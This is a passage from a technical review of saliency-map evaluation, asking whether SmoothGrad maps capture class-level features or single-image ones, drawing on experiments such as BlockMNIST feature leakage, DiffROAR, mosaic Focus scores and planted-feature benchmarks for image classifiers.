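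To check whether the scores depend on what a network has learned, the group deliberately damaged networks, training 175 in all. They added noise to 5, 10 or 30 per cent of the layers, or trained on data with the same percentages of wrong labels. MeGe and ReCo fell as the damage increased. A standard measure of faithfulness, which checks whether removing the pixels a map marks as important lowers the class score, hardly changed.

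Training on wrong labels is the more informative test. A network can only fit a mislabelled image by memorising it, so its maps should come to depend more on individual images. MeGe fell, as expected if it detects this dependence. But MeGe also fell when noise was added to the weights, which makes the networks differ from each other without making any of them rely more on a particular photograph. So the score responds to differences between networks, whatever their cause.

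### Networks with a limited slope

The largest improvement in these experiments came from using 1-Lipschitz networks. The outputs of such a network for two inputs never differ by more than the distance between the inputs, so its gradient is never longer than 1. Fel and colleagues trained these networks on CIFAR-10 to roughly 78 per cent accuracy, about the same as their ResNet-18s. MeGe and ReCo rose for every method except Grad-CAM++. SmoothGrad had the highest ReCo of all seven methods on these networks, ahead of RISE and the raw gradient, although it had been far behind Grad-CAM on the ResNets.

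If limiting the slope helps, it must do so indirectly, by leading training to different solutions. Any network whose slope never exceeds 50 can be made 1-Lipschitz by dividing all its class scores by 50. The resulting network makes the same predictions and ranks the pixels in the same order, so its MeGe and ReCo are unchanged when rank correlation is used as the distance.

The architecture may matter just as much. The 1-Lipschitz network had only three convolutional layers, average-pooling, and units that pass on a fraction of each negative number instead of replacing it with zero. Woerl and her co-authors had found that extra layers, ReLU units and max-pooling all make gradients less consistent between training runs. Comparing the network with the same one without the limit on its slope would show how much of the gain comes from the limit, but the published comparison is with a ResNet-18.

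### From surviving removal to class features

Suppose a map does survive the removal of its image. How much closer does that bring us to a feature of the class?

If a map survives when its image is left out of training, memorisation is an unlikely explanation, and the survival is evidence that the network learned a general rule. Fel goes further and infers that the explanation draws on several images. But, as with the stability theorems, the maps of different photographs can still have nothing in common. For example, networks that all learned the score $x_1x_2$ would have a MeGe of 1, even though the gradient of that score, $(x_2, x_1)$, changes with the image.

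A map may also survive because of training images from other classes. A network may learn from fireboats, gazelles and everything else that sharp outlines are useful. The outline of a left-out gazelle then lights up largely because of photographs of other things. ReCo partly guards against this. Fel and Vigouroux compute each map for the class its network predicted, so when two networks disagree, one map may be for "gazelle" and the other for "fireboat". A method that traces the same outline for every class will score badly on ReCo.

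At the other extreme, the support may come from very few images. Suppose a dataset contains four nearly identical photographs of one gazelle, taken in quick succession. When one is held out, the chance that the other three are all in the same fold as it is $(1/5)^3$, or 0.8 per cent. In the other 99.2 per cent of cases, the network has trained on at least one near-copy, and the map may persist for that reason alone. Putting each burst of photographs into a single fold would prevent this.

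A low MeGe doesn't show that a map depended on the missing photograph, because removing a whole fold changes much more than one image. With 60,000 images and five folds, each network leaves out 12,000. Any two networks share 36,000 training images, and each has trained on 12,000 that the other hasn't. When their maps of one gazelle differ, the missing photograph is only one of 24,000 differences between their training sets, and chance events during training can also change the maps. A high MeGe is more impressive because the maps remain similar despite all these differences.

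Like the other measures of agreement, MeGe gives a perfect score to a method that always returns the same picture. Such a method has a ReCo of 0 under the usual definitions of the rates, because no threshold can separate distances that are all equal. (Under the printed formula, its ReCo is undefined.) A method therefore needs to do well on both scores. In these experiments, SmoothGrad does so only on the 1-Lipschitz networks, if at all.

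The five networks would allow a sharper test than the one the group ran. For each image, four networks trained on it and one didn't, which gives six pairs where both networks trained on the image and four where only one did. The two networks in every pair share three of the five folds of training data. If the average distance between maps were 0.25 for the pairs where one network hadn't trained on the image and 0.24 for the pairs where both had, leaving the image out would account for only 0.01, and the rest would come from ordinary differences between networks. The group discarded the six pairs because shared memorisation could make their maps agree, but the comparison would measure that extra agreement. Running it for SmoothGrad and the raw gradient would show whether smoothing makes a map less dependent on training with its own image, and would require no further training.

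## Comparing smoothed maps across images and classes

Direct comparisons between images give little evidence that smoothing makes raw gradient maps reflect the class more. In a study of handwritten digits, maps of the same digit were slightly more alike than maps of different digits, by 0.025 in rank correlation before smoothing and 0.030 after. These comparisons use one network and vary the image, the class or both. They can separate the effect of the class on a map from that of the image, but any quirk of the network that appears in all its maps for a class counts as part of the class effect.

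### Predicting maps from digits

Tan (2023), in *The Generalizability of Explanations*, used MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. MNIST avoids two of the usual obstacles to comparing maps pixel by pixel, because its digits are centred and always white on black. Smilkov and colleagues note that, with this consistent colouring, a positive gradient counts in favour of the class in every picture.

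Tan reasons that a well-trained network should rely on similar features in similar pictures, such as the legs or tails of horses. Good maps should therefore follow a rule that a second network can learn. Tan tests this in four steps.

1. Train a digit classifier (Tan's was 98.5 per cent accurate) and compute a map for every picture.
2. Train an autoencoder to produce the map from the picture. An autoencoder is a network that squeezes its input into a short code, here 128 numbers, and expands the code again.
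3. Predict the maps of test pictures and compare them with the real maps.
4. Compare the predicted maps with each other, within and between digit classes, using 500 samples per class.

Step 3 gives a score for learnability, which is the average of three numbers:

$$DL = \frac{TA + SC + PC}{3}.$$

$TA$ is the share of the predicted map's top quarter of pixels that also belong to the real map's top quarter, $SC$ is Spearman's rank correlation and $PC$ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. Step 4 gives a score for how well the maps separate the classes:

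$$VP = \left(\overline{SC}_{\text{within}} - \overline{SC}_{\text{between}}\right) + \frac{\bar d_{\text{between}} - \bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{within}}}.$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the latent codes of the predicted maps. Tan gets these codes from the encoder of another autoencoder, trained to reproduce the digits themselves. The final score is $VP \times DL$.

| | Learnability | Within-class advantage, rank correlation | Within-class advantage, latent distance | Final score |
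|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.622 | 0.025 | 0.364 | 0.241 |
| Raw gradient, smoothed | 0.752 | 0.030 | 0.654 | 0.514 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.383 | 0.111 | 0.401 | 0.196 |
| Input×Gradient, smoothed | 0.424 | 0.299 | 0.681 | 0.415 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.413 | 0.107 | 0.378 | 0.200 |
| Integrated Gradients, smoothed | 0.444 | 0.304 | 0.656 | 0.426 |
| Random maps | 0.083 | 0.035 | 0.204 | 0.019 |

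Smoothing more than doubles the final scores of all three methods, and Tan concludes that it significantly improves the generalisability of explanations. Tan does not report the noise level or the number of noisy copies.

### Where the gain comes from

Rank correlation contributes almost nothing to the raw gradient's gain from smoothing. If the within-class advantage in rank correlation had stayed at 0.025, the smoothed maps would have scored 0.511 instead of 0.514. Higher learnability alone would have raised the score from 0.241 to 0.293, and nearly all the rest of the gain comes from the latent distance.

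A saliency map can be easy to learn without showing features of the class. An autoencoder could learn the gradient of the earlier score $x_1x_2$ perfectly by swapping the two inputs, yet that map is different for every image. Averaging over noise makes a map change more slowly from one image to the next, so it becomes easier to predict, whether the part that remains belongs to the class or to the image.

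The autoencoder learned nothing from the random maps, since its predictions matched the real maps no better than chance. But its predictions for two pictures of the same digit were still more alike than those for different digits, by 0.035. This within-class advantage is larger than the one for the raw gradient, smoothed or not. The similarity must come from the digits that the autoencoder received as input. Its best prediction for a random map is nearly the same value everywhere, but faint traces of the digit probably remain, and rank correlation gives faint differences as much weight as strong ones. A within-class advantage of 0.030 is therefore not evidence of class features in the maps.

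The latent distance is harder to dismiss, because the smoothed gradient's 0.654 is well above the 0.204 for random maps. Predicted maps of different digits were 65 per cent further apart than maps of the same digit, up from 36 per cent before smoothing. But the encoder had learned to encode digits, not maps. If smoothing turns scattered dots into strokes, the codes will separate the digits better because the maps look more like images of digits.

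The test could also miss a real gain. The autoencoder's predictions leave out whatever it couldn't learn, which for raw gradients likely includes much of the speckle. In the earlier ripple example, the raw gradient is $1 + 3\cos(10x)$. An autoencoder too coarse to follow the ripple would predict about 1 for every image, with or without smoothing, so the comparison would show no improvement even though smoothing had made the real maps much more alike. The difference in rank correlation also depends on how similar all the maps already are, and Tan describes the raw gradient maps as relatively homogeneous. If maps of different digits already correlate at 0.95, the within-class advantage can't exceed 0.05.

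### The shape of the digit

For Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients, smoothing raises the rank-correlation advantage from about 0.11 to 0.30, far above the level for random maps. As on Fashion-MNIST, multiplying by the input makes the map zero at black pixels (given a black baseline for Integrated Gradients), so an unsmoothed map can be nonzero only on the digit itself. Two images of a 3 then get similar maps because the digits have similar shapes, even if the gradients are unrelated.

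The table supports this explanation. After smoothing, the advantage is 0.030 without the multiplication and ten times as large with it. If smoothing gave the gradient the same positive value at every pixel, the Input×Gradient map would just be the digit, and it would separate the classes as well as the pictures themselves do. Smilkov and colleagues warned of this effect in 2017, noting that an edge in the picture can create an edge in the product even if the gradient map has none.

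The digit may not be the only source, however, because smoothing changes what the product contains. If Tan multiplied each gradient by the noisy pixel value, as one would when smoothing the whole method, the average for pixel $i$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(x_i+z_i)\,\partial_i f(x+z)\right] = x_i\,\partial_i f_\sigma(x) + \sigma^2\,\partial_i^2 f_\sigma(x).$$

The second term follows from Stein's lemma. It depends on the curvature of the blurred score and doesn't vanish at black pixels, so the smoothed map can be nonzero outside the digit.

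To measure how much the digit contributes, one could multiply each digit by the smoothed gradient of a randomly chosen picture and repeat the comparison. If the advantage stayed near 0.30, it would come from the digits. Smoothing also made the autoencoder worse at predicting the top quarter of pixels for these two methods. The score fell from 0.515 to 0.488 for Input×Gradient and from 0.543 to 0.508 for Integrated Gradients.

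In Tan's main comparison of eight methods, Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values on the backward pass, had the largest rank-correlation advantage, 0.193, without any smoothing. In Smilkov's comparison, it seemed the worst at distinguishing two classes in the same picture. So a method can give similar maps for similar images while barely responding to the class it is supposed to explain.

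### Two classes in one picture

When Tan compares a three with a seven, both the picture and the class change. A photograph of two different objects lets researchers change the class while keeping the picture fixed. Smilkov and colleagues computed a map for each class, such as "cat" and "dog", scaled both maps to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted one from the other. They coloured positive differences red and negative ones blue. If a method follows the class, one animal would be red and the other blue. If it marks the same edges for every class, the picture would be grey.

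"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports that, judged by eye, SmoothGrad separated the objects better than the raw gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did. Scaling the maps before subtracting them may have contributed to this result. Raw gradients often contain a few extreme pixels. If one pixel is ten times as strong as the animal, scaling reduces the animal to 0.1, and the difference between the maps looks grey there. Averaging over noise reduces these extremes, so it can make the colours stronger even if the map is no more selective.

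Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, scored maps numerically instead of judging them by eye. They arranged four photographs in a two-by-two mosaic, two from a target class and two from other classes, and computed a map for the target class. Their Focus score is the share of the map's positive values that fall on the two target photographs. A method that ignores the class should score 0.5. The table shows the averages for ResNet-18.

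| | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and cats | 0.497 | 0.504 | 0.973 |
| Museum artworks, by medium | 0.526 | 0.608 | 0.894 |
| Indoor scenes | 0.568 | 0.689 | 0.925 |
| ImageNet | 0.583 | 0.608 | 0.879 |

Across three architectures, SmoothGrad never scored above 0.583, and the researchers call its explanations class-agnostic. Poor network accuracy doesn't explain the low scores, because SmoothGrad scored at chance level even on the dogs-and-cats network, which was almost 99 per cent accurate.

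I think "class-agnostic" is too strong. The gradient shows where a small change would alter the dog score, and changing a cat photograph can do that too, so a map can be accurate even if it spreads over all four photographs. The evaluation score does show that the strength of a SmoothGrad map is a poor guide to which photograph belongs to the class.

Arias-Duart's group did not test the raw gradient, so their scores don't show what smoothing changed. Satkiewicz and colleagues tested both raw and smoothed gradients on mosaics and found almost no difference. This measurement deserves more weight than the impression from a few coloured pictures. Neither group compared the maps of two images of the same class, although each of Arias-Duart's mosaics contains such a pair. In a mosaic with two dogs, a map that fell entirely on the dogs might mark the ears of one and the collar of the other.

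### Following a smoothed gradient

Research on adversarial robustness, a network's resistance to small changes designed to fool it, has produced the most striking pictures of class features. One defence, randomised smoothing, averages the network's output over noisy copies of the image. If the averaged network gives its two leading classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05 under noise of 0.5, no change to the image shorter than 0.73 can alter the prediction.

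In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) changed ImageNet photographs in 300 steps to raise the score of another class. At each step they averaged the gradients of the class score over 20 noisy copies, which is the SmoothGrad formula. They limited the total change to length 40, enough to change a typical pixel value by about a tenth of its range.

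An ordinary network without smoothing only made the photographs grainy, while the smoothed network produced recognisable features of the target class whatever the starting photograph. Low noise produced features scattered over the frame, and high noise tended to produce one coherent object.

The comparison does not establish that SmoothGrad maps contain class features, because it changes both the training and the averaging. The smoothed network was trained on noisy images, while the ordinary one was not. The researchers also tested an adversarially trained smoothed network, but not an ordinary network smoothed only after training, which is how people normally use SmoothGrad.

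Training with noise probably matters a lot. Smilkov's group found that it makes maps cleaner even without averaging, and that combining the two gives the cleanest maps. When Kaur and colleagues used a single noisy copy per step, the pictures looked only slightly less developed than those made with more copies, though one terrier had fewer ears. This doesn't quite rule out an effect of averaging, because using fresh noise at each of the 300 steps also averages over many noisy copies.

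The pictures also combine hundreds of gradients, and a SmoothGrad map is only one of them. After the first few steps, the gradient is computed on an image that already contains traces of the target class. Simonyan's class pictures were also made by following raw gradients, and his group called the map from a single gradient image-specific. A class-like final picture shows that the network has learned features of the class, but not that they are visible in the map of one photograph.

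In Kaur's picture grid, all the pictures in a row start from the same photograph, and all those in a column target the same class. Comparing the first gradients down a column would show what maps for one class have in common across images, and comparing them along a row would show what changes with the class. But the published grids contain only the finished pictures, which Kaur and colleagues judged by eye.

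### Why training with noise might help

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) derives how the training loss on noisy images depends on the noise level. It identifies an objective that aligns gradients and connects this to Kaur's pictures.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, begin with the best possible classifier. If all classes are equally common, it gives class $y$ the probability

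$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)}{\sum_j p(x \mid j)}.$$

Suppose the background is independent of the class. Its probability is then a factor in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. Changing the background has no effect, so the gradient there is zero. They argue that robust training brings real networks closer to this ideal, but they support this mainly with experiments.

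They compared the gradients of ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with $\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y)$, the direction in which an image would become more typical of its class. They estimated this direction with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. As robustness training became stronger, the gradients first became more similar to this direction and then less similar. Accuracy fell steeply in the most robust networks. The pattern held for several kinds of robustness training, including randomised smoothing.

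Similarity to that direction doesn't separate the class part from the image part, though. Suppose that the images of each class scatter around a typical picture $\mu_y$ with the same Gaussian spread $s$. Then

$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y) = \frac{\mu_y - x}{s^2}, \qquad \nabla_x \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(j \mid x)} = \frac{\mu_y - \mu_j}{s^2}.$$

The direction on the left contains the image itself, so it changes from photograph to photograph. The gradient on the right shows how the best classifier weighs class $y$ against class $j$, and it is constant across photographs. A network could therefore score higher on this measure if its gradients were more image-specific than the best classifier's.

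### Averaging gradients over a class

One way to get a map of the class is to average the raw gradients of many of its images instead of many noisy copies of one image:

$$R_c = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} M_c(x_i).$$

Qi's tutorial in Howard, Qi and Silva (2026), *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, uses such averages on mathematical data. The network predicted whether an elliptic curve, a kind of cubic equation, has rank 0 or 1, and was correct for 99.88 per cent of the test curves. Its input for each curve was a list of 1,229 numbers, one for each prime below 10,000, so a given position had exactly the same meaning for every curve.

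After one pass through the training data, the class-averaged gradient looked like noise. Later it became smooth and concentrated on the small primes, where the averages of the two classes also differ most. This difference isn't visible in any single curve. So a class-averaged gradient can reveal a class pattern without added noise, at least when the inputs are aligned. Qi did not compare the averaged gradients with the maps of single curves.

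That comparison would make $R_c$ a useful reference for SmoothGrad. The squared length of the class average, divided by the average squared length of the single maps, measures how much of a typical map the class average accounts for. This share is 1 if all the maps are identical and about $1/m$ if they are unrelated. Two earlier examples show how it responds to smoothing. In the ripple example, the images are spread evenly over one full wave. In the example with the score $x_1x_2$, half the images contain the second feature, and the maps show the gradient for the first.

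| | Share before smoothing | Share at $\sigma = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ripple on a shared slope | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| One feature depends on another | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the ripple example, smoothing leaves the class average at 1 and shrinks only the departures from it. A real network could behave differently, because a noisy copy doesn't look like any photograph of the class. If smoothing changed $R_c$ itself, a higher share would mean the maps have something new in common, which might have little to do with how the network recognises clean photographs.

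### Aligned brain scans

Brain scans are complex images, but researchers can align them by warping each person's scan to a common atlas. In *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models*, Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2022) trained networks to recognise from a scan what a person was doing or feeling, such as moving the tongue or looking at faces. They used three datasets of 44 to 58 people, with ten training runs on each dataset. Their version of SmoothGrad averaged absolute gradients over 50 noisy copies of each scan.

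The researchers compared each person's saliency maps with a group map of the brain regions whose activity distinguishes one mental state from the others. The group map came from a standard statistical analysis of the scans, without a neural network. Both raw gradient and SmoothGrad maps of single people resembled it more than Integrated Gradients maps did, but the researchers tested each method against a common baseline method, not SmoothGrad against the raw gradient. They had also combined the maps from many trials and all ten networks for each person, which would remove much of the speckle even without SmoothGrad.

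The raw gradient and SmoothGrad maps, which looked most like the group pattern, were worse than Integrated Gradients maps at finding what the networks relied on. Thomas and colleagues deleted the parts of each scan that a map ranked highest, and they had to delete more with the raw gradient and SmoothGrad maps before accuracy fell to chance.

Thomas and colleagues did not report how well a person's map for tongue movement matched the group map for another task, such as hand movement, so the resemblance could include regions that matter for every task. No study from 2025 or 2026 has turned up, in brain imaging or elsewhere, that measures how similar smoothed maps are within and between classes, though one may exist. Thomas and colleagues have published their code and the brain activity maps for each trial, so others could run the comparison on aligned images.

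## Tests on images whose informative features are known

Nobody knows for certain which pixels of an ordinary photograph a network relies on, so its saliency map is hard to check. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the informative features themselves. If they put the only useful clue in a different place in each image, they know which pixels matter in a given image and which matter only in others. In the main experiment of this kind, the raw gradients of ordinary networks marked both kinds of pixels, and SmoothGrad did not remove the marks on pixels that matter only in other images.

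### A digit that changes places

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image consists of two 28-by-28-pixel squares, one above the other. One square contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, contains a pattern of lines that carries no information about the class. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

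The group trained a ResNet-18 and a small fully connected network, and both classified 99.99 per cent of test pictures correctly. Blacking out the null block changed almost no predictions, so the networks must have relied on the digit. Yet their raw gradients highlighted the null block as well.

Shah et al. proposed that the map for one image also highlights places where other images have their digits, which they called feature leakage. To test this, they trained new networks on images with the digit always at the top. The null block still contained the same lines but was now dark in the maps. Only the position of digits in the rest of the dataset had changed, so this is convincing evidence for leakage.

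The result also held for other pairs of digits and for all ten digits at once. Leftovers from the random starting weights can't explain it, because the gradients after training were at least ten times as large as those before training and uncorrelated with them.

A leaked mark is still a correct derivative, because drawing part of a digit in the null block could well change the score. Shah and colleagues concede that this seems natural in hindsight, but they point out that people use these maps to find what mattered in a particular image. A viewer would wrongly conclude that the lines in the null block influenced the prediction.

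Adversarially trained networks, which learn from images altered to fool them, instead had raw gradients that marked the digit and left the null block dark. Following such networks' gradients for many steps is known to produce recognisable pictures of a class, but here their single gradient maps were more specific to the image than those of the other networks.

### Why a network marks an empty place

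The group proved that leakage can occur in a simplified version of the task. In their smallest case, each "image" is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, depending on the class, and the other nine are zero, so the last five never contain any information.

The theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units in the limit of infinite width. Earlier work showed that if training such a network converges, it converges to a max-margin classifier, whose smallest margin of correct classification on any training example is as large as possible for weights of a given size. Shah's group proved that there is a max-margin classifier whose gradient is equally large at every place where a signal can occur and zero everywhere else. The theorem also covers signals that are blocks of pixels with a little noise.

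The proof gives the classifier explicitly. For ten numbers, and up to a constant factor, its score is

$$f(x) = \max(0,\,1+s) - \max(0,\,1-s), \qquad s = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5.$$

The network adds the values at the five places and classifies the image by the sign of the total. This works for every example because only one of the five values is ever nonzero. The score depends on these values only through their sum, so it has the same slope for each of them. An image with its signal in the third place gets the same map as one with its signal in the fifth.

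In trained networks with 10,000 hidden units, the gradients likewise gave equal weight to all five places. In networks of the same size trained to resist changes of up to 0.35 in every number, the gradients marked only the place that held the signal.

In this example the raw gradient map is already the same for every image, so the class average accounts for all of it and smoothing cannot increase that share. The map correctly shows where information can occur in the dataset, but it does not identify the place that matters in a particular image. Real raw gradients presumably lie somewhere between this case and a purely image-specific map, so their share of dataset-level information has to be measured before anyone can say that smoothing increased it.

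### What smoothing does to leakage

Shah and colleagues ran SmoothGrad on BlockMNIST at noise levels of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and report the same outcome for all three. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these levels cover the recommended range and go well beyond it.

| Network and dataset | Does SmoothGrad mark the null block? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network, digit at top or bottom | Yes |
| Ordinary network, digit always at top | No |
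| Adversarially trained network, digit at top or bottom | No |

The evidence for SmoothGrad consists of example pictures. For raw gradients, the group also counted how many of the highest-ranked pixels fell in the null block, but they did not publish this count for SmoothGrad. No later study seems to have reported it, so it is unknown whether the leak grows or shrinks as the noise increases.

The formula for the ten-number classifier implies that the gradient for every noisy copy is a multiple of the same pattern, five equal entries followed by five zeros. The average is therefore also a multiple of that pattern. Smoothing can change the overall size of the map, but it cannot remove the leak at any noise level.

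The robust network is more interesting. The group could not derive its exact form, but they conjectured that, up to a constant,

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \big[\max(0,\,3x_i-1) - \max(0,\,-3x_i-1)\big].$$

This score ignores any place whose value is within a third of zero, so the raw gradient marks only the signal. (They state the conjecture for perturbations close to 0.5. With five informative places, this formula already fails at 0.4, although it does withstand the 0.35 used in the experiment.)

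Noise pushes an empty place past the threshold with probability $2\Phi(-1/(3\sigma))$, and the place's smoothed score is proportional to that probability. The numbers run from −1 to 1, so the recommended noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range means a $\sigma$ of 0.2 to 0.4. The last column of the table gives the share of a typical map that the class average accounts for, as defined for class-averaged gradients.

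| Noise level | Place with the signal | Each empty place | Share due to class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.85 |

So smoothing makes these maps far more alike across images of the class, entirely by marking features the image lacks, as in the earlier example with horns and stripes. Neither formula ever has a negative slope, so averaging absolute gradients would give the same numbers.

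SmoothGrad showed no leakage in the robust BlockMNIST networks, even at a noise level of 0.5, probably because a digit covers many pixels and noise almost never produces a whole digit by chance. A digit with 100 white pixels is a vector of length 10, whereas independent pixel noise moves the image only about 0.5 along the digit's direction. The noise is therefore 0.05 relative to the digit, and the formula gives a leak below one in a billion. Noise can more easily produce a small feature by chance. A feature of only four white pixels has a length of 2, and its leak would be 0.18.

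This leads to two predictions for BlockMNIST, which can be tested with the group's count of highly ranked pixels in the null block. In ordinary networks, the count should stay high as the noise level rises. If it fell towards the count for robust networks, the leak would have to come from local fluctuations in the gradient, and the summing explanation would be wrong for ordinary networks. In robust networks, the count should stay low until the noise is strong enough to resemble the features they use. A rise at a noise level of 0.1 or 0.2 would suggest that they respond to small fragments of a digit rather than to its whole shape.

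### Measuring the leak in other networks

*Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) measures the leak in BlockMNIST, although for Integrated Gradients. The score is the length of the part of the map in the null block, so lower is better.

| Training | Leakage | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.657 | 99.12 |
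| Ordinary, with a smoothed version of ReLU | 3.533 | 98.52 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty on curvature | 4.258 | 98.48 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty on large gradients | 3.461 | 94.56 |
| Adversarial, one-step attack | 3.324 | 99.02 |
| Adversarial, repeated attack | 2.313 | 98.97 |

The two changes that smooth the network itself are the closest in aim to SmoothGrad. A smoothed ReLU reduced leakage by only 3 per cent, and the curvature penalty increased it by 16 per cent. Yang and colleagues conclude that curvature doesn't cause the leak. This fits the ten-number example, where the leak comes from adding up places, not from sharp bends in the score.

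They also find that resistance to attack is not enough to suppress leakage, since penalizing large gradients made networks more robust but left most of the leakage in place. The contrast that Shah's group drew therefore depends on the kind of robust training.

However, like the L2 distance, this score shrinks when the gradient does, so some of the 37 per cent drop under the stronger adversarial training may come from smaller class scores rather than a different pattern.

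### DiffROAR

To test raw gradients on photographs, where nobody knows the informative pixels, Shah's group devised a measure called DiffROAR.

1. Train a network and rank the pixel values of every image by the size of their raw gradient.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top $k$ per cent of each image and another that keeps only the bottom $k$ per cent. Set everything else to zero.
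3. Train a new network of the same architecture on each copy and measure its test accuracy.
4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first.

A positive result means that the highly ranked pixels are more useful for recognising the class. A random ranking gives zero on average. The group averaged the results over five runs.

For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-10, a set of 80,000 photographs in ten broad classes, DiffROAR was negative whenever the test kept less than about 40 per cent of each image, meaning that new networks learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest. On Fashion-MNIST, ranking pixels by the gradients of an ordinary fully connected network worked no better than ranking them at random. DiffROAR was positive on photographs of house numbers.

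When 20 per cent of each image was kept, the differences for three other architectures were roughly −5, 2 and 1 percentage points for ordinary networks and about 15 points after adversarial training. On the house numbers, with 10 per cent kept, robust networks scored 10 to 30 points higher than ordinary ones.

Leakage would explain the poor scores if large gradients often fall where other photographs have their features, but DiffROAR can't confirm this because it doesn't show where the features are. The shape of the mask may also affect the scores. If the largest gradients trace the outline of a gazelle, deleting them leaves a gazelle-shaped gap from which a new network could learn the class. The group partly addressed this by filling the gaps on CIFAR-10 with random noise, which should hide the outline better, and the results didn't change.

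The DiffROAR results cover only raw gradients. They give a reason to distrust raw gradients, the usual starting point for saliency maps, but don't measure how smoothing changes them.

### Planted features and SmoothGrad scores

*Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) provides the most useful numbers for SmoothGrad. Its first dataset, Hard MNIST, places a digit at a random position on a coloured background, among irrelevant smaller digits and patches of noise. The second contains chest X-rays, with a faint patch of noise added at a random position in every "normal" image. Moving the patch to the pneumonia images reduced accuracy from 100 per cent to zero, so the network must have relied on the patch alone.

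The test measures the overlap between a map's top $n$ pixels and the $n$ pixels of the planted feature, using the same overlap measure as the comparisons between networks. FullGrad, one of the methods in the table, adds the contributions of the network's bias terms to the gradient.

| Overlap with the planted feature | Hard MNIST | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.117 | 0.017 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.252 | 0.045 |
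| Grad-CAM | 0.295 | 0.000 |
| FullGrad | 0.389 | 0.528 |

An overlap of 0.252 means that about 40 per cent of SmoothGrad's top pixels were on the digit, compared with 21 per cent for the raw gradient. Because the digit moves between images, this means SmoothGrad was better at locating the feature of the individual image. If smoothing mainly replaced image-specific marks with marks shared by the class, one would expect the overlap to fall.

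The overlap doesn't show where the other 60 per cent are. They could be on the small digits, on the background, or where other images have their digit, which in this dataset can be almost anywhere. On the X-rays, both methods nearly always missed the patch. Smoothing may be a poor tool for that task, since the added noise can hide a faint patch.

The researchers also trained networks to give misleading gradients that highlighted the top left corner. On Hard MNIST, the raw gradient's overlap with the digit fell to 0.002, while SmoothGrad's was 0.158. Evidently, the gradient still responded to the digit in some of the noisy copies.

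In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) add a trigger pattern to some training images and relabel these images as a target class, so that the network learns to predict that class from the trigger alone. To test a map, they replace the pixels it ranks highest with those of the clean image and check whether the original prediction returns. The benchmark covers nine methods, including SmoothGrad and the raw gradient.

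This design is well suited to separating class features from single-image features, because it includes both a watermark common to many images and invisible triggers generated separately for each image. If smoothing specifically brings out shared features, it should improve on the raw gradient more for the watermark than for the per-image triggers. The two kinds of trigger also differ in visibility, so a fair comparison would have to use triggers that are equally visible.

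Other benchmarks are less suitable, often because their ground truth can be disputed. In the simplest version of *XAI-TRIS* (2023), a T near the top left indicates one class and an L near the bottom right indicates the other. The missing L in a T image is evidence for the class, so a mark in the empty bottom right corner is not necessarily leakage. BlockMNIST avoids this ambiguity because the null block is the same for both classes. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes a harder version of the task, in which the T and L shift and rotate from image to image.

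*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) hides six kinds of geometric shape in crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds don't predict the class, so a saliency map that highlights them is wrong. However, the dataset was made to challenge coarse maps such as Grad-CAM's. *Opportunities and limitations of explaining quantum machine learning* (2024) checks SmoothGrad against known informative features, but its inputs are lists of six numbers rather than images.

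*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) compares SmoothGrad with other methods on real ImageNet photographs, using hand-drawn object outlines as the ground truth. If a network recognised gazelles partly by dry grass, a map that correctly marked the grass would score lower for doing so.

### From blocks to photographs

Tests with planted features can give clear results because the images are so simple. A BlockMNIST digit has only two possible positions and never overlaps the null block. In a photograph, the same pixels may show both the edge of a horn and the texture of the grass behind it, so a mark there can't be assigned to one feature. The theorem also covers only networks with a single hidden layer, and deep networks may combine information from different parts of an image in ways other than addition.

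Position is another difference between BlockMNIST and photographs. The BlockMNIST networks learned exactly where digits occur. When networks trained with the digit at the top were tested with it at the bottom, their accuracy fell from 100 per cent to about 55, barely better than guessing. A gazelle can appear almost anywhere in a photograph, so leaked marks would be spread over the whole frame and could look like ordinary speckle. In that case, some of the speckle that SmoothGrad removes would be information about the class, and the smoothed map would be more specific to the photograph than the raw one. The gain on Hard MNIST is compatible with this, but smoothing could have produced the same gain by removing only meaningless fluctuations.

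## What smoothing loses about the single image

The more noise SmoothGrad adds, the further its map moves from the raw gradient of the same photograph. This loses information about how the network responds to tiny changes in that photograph. But a map can differ from the raw gradient without describing the network less accurately, and tests that delete the highlighted pixels give conflicting results about which map is better.

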